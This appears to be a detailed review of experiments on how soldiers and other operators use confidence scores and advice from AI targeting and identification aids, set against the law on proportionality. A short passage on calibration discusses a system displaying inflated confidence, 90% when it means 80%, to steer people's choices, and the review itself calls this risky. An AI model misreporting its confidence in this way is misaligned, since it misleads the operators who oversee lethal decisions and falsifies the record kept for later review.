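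The extended formula is still not the legal test. It measures civilian harm and military advantage in the same unit, whereas the legal test is whether the harm is "excessive" compared with the advantage, and the law gives no way to convert one into the other. In a 2012 review of commentaries, scholarship and court decisions, Wright concluded that nobody can define "excessive". In its commentary on the treaty, the ICRC accepts that commanders have "a fairly broad margin of judgment".

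Software may narrow that margin. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that military AI is already changing the law, which has so far relied on the fairly subjective standard of the reasonable commander. A program can estimate how many people are in a house and how far a blast will reach, but it cannot determine how many of their deaths would be justified by destroying a tank.

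### What soldiers say they would need

US Army researchers have asked soldiers how much confidence an AI would have to report before they would act on it. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides, describes two questionnaires from a series that the researchers ran between December 2023 and September 2024. In one, 22 people answered 18 questions about three kinds of target: a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle. The questions covered different phases of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

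The other was a pilot study with 10 people and 16 questions. It compared scenarios under "weapons free", when soldiers may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, and "weapons tight", when they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.

The slides gave no results for either questionnaire, but Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) published a summary in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Respondents wanted the AI to report at least 60% confidence before they would act, and the mean was between 70% and 80%. The researchers warn that the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

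The soldiers' figures of 70% and 80% probably shouldn't be read as thresholds for firing, because some of the questions were about earlier phases of the kill chain, when acting on a false alarm may lead to little more than a second look. As firing thresholds, they would imply that a wrongful attack is only about 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a missed target, and 200 to 300 of every thousand attacks at those levels would be wrong. The summary doesn't separate humans from vehicles, weapons tight from weapons free, or firing from the other phases, so we can't tell from it how confident the soldiers would need to be before killing a person.

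In written answers to another questionnaire, which 88 people completed, respondents asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some suggested 100% for recognising civilians and friendly troops. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figures, because accuracy is measured across all of a system's identifications, while confidence applies to a single one. A system that is right 90% of the time can still report 70% confidence for some targets.

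The soldiers also asked for success and failure rates from similar missions and for tests by disinterested third parties. Both requests were sensible because this evidence would help show whether the AI's scores are calibrated.

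## Whether showing confidence helps operators rely on a system rightly

A confidence score can change how readily an operator follows advice without making the operator any better at spotting wrong advice, so it may not improve decisions as the soldiers who ask for one presumably expect. Researchers measure the two effects separately, as sensitivity (how well a person tells right advice from wrong) and response bias (how readily the person agrees with any advice).

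Suppose three operators each receive 100 pieces of right advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice:

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

If H is the share of right advice that an operator follows, and F is the share of wrong advice, then

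d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 69% into 0.5, 84% into 1 and 93% into 1.5. Percentages below 50% become negative, so 31% becomes −0.5. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

B is more cautious than A but no better at telling right advice from wrong. B rejects 19 more pieces of wrong advice than A, but also 15 more pieces of right advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the system is right. With equal numbers of right and wrong advice, B makes 62 mistakes and A makes 66. If the system is right three times as often as it is wrong, B makes 124 mistakes in 400 decisions and A makes 98. C makes fewer mistakes than A in both cases.

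Expectations alone can shift a soldier's bias. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a simulation in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village. Those who had read a warning of a general threat reported more hostile contacts. They were not significantly better at detecting the real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies.

### Aids against friendly fire

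Several early experiments studied devices meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. The soldier's weapon sends a laser or microwave query, and equipment worn by a friendly soldier sends back a reply. As with the radio queries in missile defence, a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

With such devices in mind, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, gave 91 college students a simpler task. The students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with or without an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance on the aid (27%) was more common than under-reliance (13%), however reliable the aid was. Some of that 27% may not be due to the aid, since a student who missed a well-hidden soldier might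 have done so without any advice.

In a study for Canada's defence research agency, published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used a shooting simulation to test whether it helps to tell people how reliable the aid is. According to Bryant, earlier researchers had not defined reliance clearly, so the team developed its own measure. They treated a shot at an enemy as a hit and a shot at a friend as a false alarm, then compared participants' response bias with the best possible bias for each condition.

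In the simplest version of that calculation, the two errors are equally bad and a share q of the targets that send no reply are enemies. The best bias is then

c = ln[(1 − q) / q] / d′

For a participant with a d′ of 1, this gives a bias of 0 if half of the targets that don't reply are enemies, and about −1.4 if 80% are. Someone who knows the figure is 80% should therefore be much more willing to shoot. A participant whose bias stayed at −0.5 would then be relying on the aid too little.

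Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and they relied on it more appropriately if the researchers told them how reliable it was. Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to how much participants relied on it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then showed the aid's reliability on the screen, in a study published in full in 2011. They compared two kinds of graphic. One dimmed and broke up as the aid became less reliable, and the other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. They tested each graphic both as part of the identification signal and separately from it, making four displays. Sensitivity was higher with the graphic that broke up. Reliance was more appropriate when the reliability was part of the signal, perhaps because participants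 could take in both at a glance.

### Pilots and mine hunters

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

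The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their initial response when it wasn't working. That last advantage would not apply to the drone over the farmland, because an operator can't undo an attack, whereas a pilot can see from the aircraft's behaviour that the first response was wrong and try another.

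The results were less encouraging in an experiment on naval mines. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults, mostly students, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained one. In some blocks of trials, an automated target recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. The system was right in 83% of the images throughout, but the researchers changed the kind of error it made:

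| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 |

The researchers told one group which setting was in use and what share of false alarms to expect, and told the other group neither. The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the system was set to report mines more readily. Their average bias fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, where a lower number means more willingness to report. In the informed group it barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues consider the steadier bias better because the share of images with mines had not changed.

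Informed participants also trusted the system more, but they were no better at finding mines. The system itself did not help much either. Once participants had some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it, compared with 81% at the low setting and 82% at the high one. Trained sonar operators might use it better, since they would recognise more of its errors.

A false-alarm rate is also awkward for an operator, who needs to know how likely a marked object is to be a mine. In this experiment, that probability was 87% at the low setting (39 of 45 rectangles) and 79% at the high one (45 of 57). If only 2% of the images had contained a mine, as might happen in a real search, it would have been about 12% and 7% at the same settings. The researchers recommend testing whether operators do better when they see this probability.

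### Confidence labels for uninhabited vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) ran one of the most direct tests of case-by-case confidence. They asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weight of each factor varied from mission to mission, and so did conditions such as rain.

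A program called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle. The proposals were right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the screen also showed whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. In training, they learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 students saw no labels. After every mission, students in both groups learned whether the program and their own choice had been right.

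The students clearly paid attention to the labels. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right proposals, took longer to reach correct decisions, and rated their workload higher. The shift in bias between the two labels was large, about one standard deviation on the plainer display and 0.7 on the more detailed one.

However, sensitivity did not differ reliably between the two labels. Overall, the students with labels were similar to those without in sensitivity, speed, workload and trust, because their extra agreement on half of the missions roughly cancelled out their extra scepticism on the other half.

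The more detailed display did improve sensitivity, by 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. It showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, and an attentive student could notice. But sensitivity improved because students accepted more of the correct proposals. They caught no more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the program.

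Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that students doing a single task at a desk are a poor substitute for trained operators who have several things to watch. They also tested only two verbal labels, and numbers might work differently. Earlier experiments they review don't settle this. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and found no benefit from numerical ratings, likelihood ratios or percentages. But Wiczorek and Manzey, whose participants had a second task to do at the same time, found that people did better with an alarm that could signal "potentially too high" as well as "too high".

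### Threat displays in virtual reality

In a test closer to combat, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, put 36 active-duty American soldiers into a virtual street and analysed the results of 29. A uniformed figure walked towards the soldier from 75 or 50 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some uniforms had only one side's pattern, while others blended both sides' patterns, with as little as 51% of the correct one. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

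Each soldier used three displays, in varying order. The simplest showed a box around the figure. Another added a horizontal bar that filled as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The third replaced the bar with a row of ten dots. The bar and the dots changed ten times a second, and this flicker was meant to convey uncertainty. The estimate became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer.

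The researchers expected both threat displays to reduce errors, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The figures' starting distance and the clarity of their uniforms mattered much more. Soldiers misjudged about 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer. They misjudged 48% of the figures in the most blended uniforms and 27% of those in unblended ones.

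The displays seemed to matter most for distant figures in unblended uniforms. The table shows the estimated share of the soldiers' calls that were wrong for unblended uniforms:

| Display | "Enemy" calls, near start | "Enemy" calls, far start | "Friendly" calls, far start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Dots | 5% | 33% | 37% |

With only a box, soldiers were careful about calling a distant figure an enemy, and 18% of those calls were wrong. With a threat display, 39% or 33% were wrong, depending on the display. On a real street, such errors could lead soldiers to shoot at friendly troops. The share of wrong "friendly" calls hardly changed, so the displays brought no visible gain in return.

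Gardony and colleagues think soldiers trusted the display more when they couldn't see the uniform well, and gave up the caution they had learned in training. The timing may have made this worse. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to respond, so many probably decided while the figure was still far off and the estimate was least accurate.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because there were so few soldiers. The paper gives a range of 1% to 22% for the bar's 39%, which can't be right because the range doesn't include 39%. The same range appears for near figures with only a box, so it may be a copying error. The 39% itself fits the difference between "enemy" and "friendly" calls that the paper reports elsewhere. The range for the dots, 20% to 47%, overlaps the range for the box, 6% to 34%. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" calls under each display, but did not directly test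 whether wrong "enemy" calls were more common with the bar or dots than with the box. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second. The result is best treated as a reason to test such displays carefully before soldiers use them.

### When a score can change a decision

To explain why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students, Tatasciore and colleagues point to a difference in what low confidence meant. In the icing experiment, the network was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. The Recommender was still right 60% of the time when it was only "somewhat" confident.

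If an operator knows only the system's advice and how often such advice is right, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should follow any advice that is right more than half the time. That includes the advice at 60%, so the label gives no reason to act differently. When there are only two options and the advice is right 25% of the time, the operator should choose the other option. If high and low confidence were equally common in the icing task, someone who always followed the advice would be right 57% of the time, while someone who followed the high-confidence advice and reversed the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time.

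Some of the pilots made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice. They did worse when that advice was right, but the rule helped them on average.

Unequal costs move the point at which advice is worth following. Suppose the system advises an attack and rejecting the advice means holding fire. With the formula for the engagement threshold, W / (W + M), the best action is:

| How often the advice is right | Both errors equally bad (threshold 50%) | Wrong attack 3 times as bad (threshold 75%) | Wrong attack 20 times as bad (threshold 95.2%) |
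|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Attack | Attack | Hold fire |
| 60% | Attack | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 25% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |

Labels of 90% and 60% change the decision only in the middle column. At the strictest threshold, the operator should hold fire in both cases, so the labels are as useless as in the students' task, though for the opposite reason. A display therefore has to distinguish scores above the mission's threshold from scores below it.

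A confidence score can also show an operator what to check. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. On average, 5 of the first 50 and 20 of the other 50 are wrong. The operator has time to check 50 and catches every error among those. Checking 50 at random would leave about 12 or 13 errors, while checking the 50 with low scores would leave 5. This may be why graded alarms helped people who had a second task. The students had only one task, and they spent longer on low-confidence proposals but did not get better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones.

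Even labels of 90% and 60% can help an operator who has evidence of their own. Suppose the operator notices something in the picture that the software ignored, and that it is twice as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Seeing it halves the odds that the advice is right. If both errors are equally bad, advice labelled 90% is still worth following, because its odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, but advice labelled 60% no longer is, because its odds fall from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1.

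So the labels could have helped the students a little. Someone with a d′ of 1 who used the labels ideally would go from about 78% correct decisions to about 80%. An experiment with 131 people could easily miss a gain that small. The finding of no overall benefit is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from labels like these, but weak evidence against a small one.

### Learning what a score is worth

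This assumes that the operator knows how often the system is right at a given confidence score. If the system is overconfident, the operator has to learn that "90%" means something lower. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience. They recruited 200 people online and showed each 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI chose which colour was more common and gave its confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. In fact, there were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

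The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores related differently to its accuracy in each. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. The overconfident AI was usually right only above about 75%, and the underconfident one was usually right above about 25%. In the last group the scores were reversed, so high confidence was a sign of error.

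| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who met the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with two numbers for each person, a general level of trust b and a sensitivity to the score w. If the AI reports confidence p, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

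ln[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. After each answer, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise, which is the gap between v and what happened. Suppose the person sees a score of 90%, the AI turns out to be wrong, and the learning rate for both numbers is 0.2. Then b falls to −0.18 and w to about 0.6, and the next score of 90% will seem to mean 76%. Such a large adjustment helps if the system is overconfident, but if it isn't, an unlucky early mistake can make the person too distrustful for a while.

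People found reversed scores much harder. In the group that saw them, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. On average, these people had learned to ignore the score but not to read it backwards.

Participants in the experiment had favorable conditions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Each participant also found out the correct answer within moments, 50 times in a row. Drone operators may wait weeks to find out what a vehicle was, if they ever do. If engineers retrain the classifier in the meantime, a correction an operator has learned for the old version may be wrong for the new one.

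### Calibrated scores and people's choices

Engineers can instead correct, or calibrate, the scores before anyone sees them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether this changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, people saw the predicted chance that a loan would be repaid and decided whether to approve it. Calibration reduced the average gap between scores and outcomes from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

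Calibration alone did not bring people's choices closely into line with the predictions, but the match was significantly stronger when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated scores to suit the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it were 80%, a system that means 80% can display 90%. None of the methods changed how much people said they trusted the system.

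Copying this in a weapon would be risky. The experiment measured how closely choices followed the predictions, and people can follow a prediction more closely without deciding better. If a commander has set a threshold of 85%, an operator who sees an inflated "90%" will approve a target that should have failed. Anyone who later investigated the attack would also find a false number in the record.

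However, a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Nizri and colleagues, found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence, because they took more of its advice. Overstating confidence can help when people reject too much good advice, but it would probably make decisions less accurate when people already accept too much advice, as in the Fort Sill experiment.

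A 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's performance but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together. Improvement depended largely on whether the person had enough knowledge that the model lacked.

### What to display

These experiments give the most support to showing the probability that the system has identified this particular target correctly, corrected for the base rate. In the Toronto shooting experiments, a general reliability figure was better than none, but such a figure can't show an operator which identifications to doubt.

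It is less clear which graphic works best. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which people understood "8 out of 10" better than a percentage, especially if they were not good with numbers. Even trained people often misread error bars. But the ten dots, which apply the same idea as "8 out of 10", did not clearly outperform the plain bar in their test. The dots are also too coarse for a strict threshold. The display rounded to the nearest 10%, so it would show both 96% and 99% as ten full dots, and an operator applying a 98% threshold couldn't tell them apart. A simple mark showing whether the score passes the mission's threshold might work better, though none of these experiments tested one.

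The virtual-reality results also suggest withholding an early estimate until it has settled, at least when the operator has time to wait. A designer could easily test this by comparing wrong "enemy" calls with and without the delay.

Displays should also show what the software has taken into account, so that operators can check its advice by seeing what it missed. More detail may not help by itself, though, since it made the students agree with the advice more often without catching more errors. Training could give operators practice in looking for what is missing.

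### Training and feedback

According to Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025), the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI calls for training, measures of algorithm confidence and user feedback. The dot experiment suggests that training should include many cases with known answers, including some in which the system is confident and wrong. Simulators and recorded missions can supply those answers much faster than combat. Operators would need new practice whenever the software or the theatre of war changes. If high confidence scores start to indicate error, engineers should fix or withdraw the system, because nearly half of the people who faced reversed scores failed to adapt.

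Without feedback, people may not notice that a system's reliability has changed. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave 80 online participants a colour-judging aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants made a judgement, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer. They switched to the aid's answer somewhat more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, but their reported trust stayed about the same in both groups. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would help people judge their own performance and adjust their trust.

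This is also a reason not to evaluate a display by asking operators whether they trust it. In the mine experiment, trust rose but detection did not improve, and the forecast users changed their behaviour while their trust stayed the same. Testers should measure sensitivity and bias directly, using cases where they know the correct answer.

Tests should also include tired operators. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained military personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats. Software marked possible targets but gave no confidence scores. Their accuracy held up, but as they grew more tired, their own confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A tired operator may therefore be a poor judge of when to overrule the software,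 even while finding as many targets as before. In real searches, the navy also uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide which equipment to send to confirm or destroy a threat.

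## Whether soldiers follow a machine's targeting advice too much or too little

A good display helps little if the operator distrusts software on principle or follows it whatever the screen shows. Several recent experiments have measured how readily people take a machine's advice about targets, and their results seem to conflict. In one, civilians changed their answer more than half the time when a robot disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from an intelligence officer.

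### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft.

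After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification and the participant could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether the advice was right. They also described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They showed no general preference for human or machine advisers. They deferred most to the human when advisers were well tested, and more to the AI when advisers were still in testing.

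Horowitz and Kahn found that the predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much, and that more knowledge corrects this. But these figures include every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall from 25% to 16% could also mean that the most knowledgeable people rejected more good advice. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from people who did badly during practice. When an AI contradicted their wrong answers, those who knew more about AI made better use of the correction, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

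The task was also hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by following an adviser.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes but did not tell them that its opinions were random.

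| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The 41.3% looks too low. The paper reports that people whose first answer was right gave in less often than people whose first answer was wrong, which implies that about 45% or more of the final answers were right. Accuracy clearly fell with either figure.

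The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People still reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box. Their confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust an adviser that deserved no trust. But the participants had little evidence that its advice was bad. The symbol was gone from the image, and nobody told them who had been right in earlier rounds. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them, which was in six of the 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the participants' mistakes, would have disagreed with the first group in about four rounds, and few people would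 notice the difference.

In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own (3.8 out of 5 versus 2.9). Given that belief, changing their answers was sensible. The experiment therefore shows that people may credit a machine with skill it has never demonstrated, but not that they ignore visible evidence of a mistake. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have yielded to a confident stranger just as often.

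### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. The design was the same, with eight conditions that combined two kinds of adviser, two descriptions of its testing, and right or wrong advice. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and they received no advice.

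To measure mistakes, the researchers used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

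The percentages are shares of all these rounds, but only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The researchers call the last row of the table algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the row seems to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to change the answer. If half of the advice was right and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then about 258 rounds had right advice, and in about 199 of them it only confirmed the cadet's answer. In the other 59 it offered a correction, and cadets accepted about 29. On these assumptions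 they rejected about half of the corrections, though the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people switched answers overall. Its summary tables count any change from the first answer in rounds with advice, and give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. The text gives 6.5% and 11.6% but doesn't define switching differently. These lower figures may count only changes towards the adviser's answer. If half of the advice was right, the counts in the table above imply that cadets made such changes in roughly 9% of the easier rounds and civilians in 14%, which is closer to the lower figures.

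The same uncertainty affects the finding about testing. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. These figures belong to the lower set, so comparing them is more informative than looking at their level. The matched civilians changed their answer at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable, but the cadets might respond in the same way if a supplier exaggerated how much its software had been tested.

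### Training, skill or the passage of time

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they say they can't prove it.

Skill is another possible explanation for the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, which is barely better than guessing. In the nine-country survey, people who did well in practice also tended to change fewer answers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five rounds with two possible answers are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

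Another problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that most people still knew little about AI. Even if people still knew little, their opinions could have shifted as more of them used chatbots and saw them make mistakes. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

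The civilians also came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. A better test of training would give the task to cadets when they arrive and again two years later, and to civilian students on the same dates.

### Strikes proposed by a machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, examines a decision closer to the one a targeting officer makes. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

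Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave more detailed information. They found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

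The effect of collateral damage can occur even if people trust machines just as much when more lives are at stake. Suppose an officer believes that 97% of the targets analysts propose are lawful, compared with 93% of those the machine proposes. If the officer requires 90% certainty for a strike that endangers few civilians and 95% for one that endangers many, the analysts' proposals pass in both cases, but the machine's pass only when few civilians are in danger. The officer's opinion of the machine is the same in both cases, but it affects the decision only when many civilians are in danger.

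Approval rates also don't measure whether the officers decided well. Suppose an explanation raises approval of the machine's proposals from 60 in 100 to 75. If a wrongful attack is 5.7 times as bad as a missed target, as the farmland drone's 85% threshold implied, the change is an improvement only if at least 13 of the 15 additional strikes hit lawful targets. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but officers may still approve the wrong target after thinking carefully.

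For the same reason, officers may trust a machine's proposals too much even if they approve them less often than analysts' proposals. If half of the proposed targets were civilian, and officers approved 95% of the analysts' proposals and 90% of the machine's, the comparison would indicate aversion to the machine, even though the officers were approving far too many strikes from both sources.

Aversion to a machine's advice would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if officers approved half as large a share of the system's proposals as of the team's, they would approve about 90 times as many strikes.

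### Labels on a screen and advice about lives

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Australia with "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, for example as a vehicle or a person, but gives no advice about whether to attack. In 2024 the researchers showed participants simulated battlefield scenes with and without the labels and asked whether they would shoot.

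The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. We would expect this if a label mostly repeats what the viewer can already see. We can infer little from this about a blurred figure at long range, where a label could add more but could also mislead. According to an Australian Army Research Centre article on the experiments, it would be too hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real battles.

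Advice can change a decision even when it adds no facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they could sacrifice soldiers, civilians or some of each. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million.

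When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Some in the robot group wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet that group changed their choices about as often as the human-advised group. With so few cadets, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the advisers. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the result is evidence that the advice influenced the cadets, but not that they judged well or badly.

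### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different evidence and counted different things:

| Study | Could people check the advice? | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly | Changed answers, in all rounds with advice | 23% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only from memory | Changed answers when the robot disagreed | 58% and 67% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | Wrong AI advice followed | 8% of cadets' rounds, 18% of civilians' |
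| *Black Box Warfare* | Better with more detailed information | Willingness to approve strikes | Lower for machine-sourced strikes |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, by looking | Decisions to shoot | No significant difference |

Part of the gap between 23% and 58% comes from a difference in counting. The 23% covers all rounds of the aircraft task, but the adviser contradicted the participant's first answer in only about half of them. If every changed answer followed a contradiction, participants gave way in about 46% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed. The true figure may be lower, since some participants may have changed an answer that the adviser had supported.

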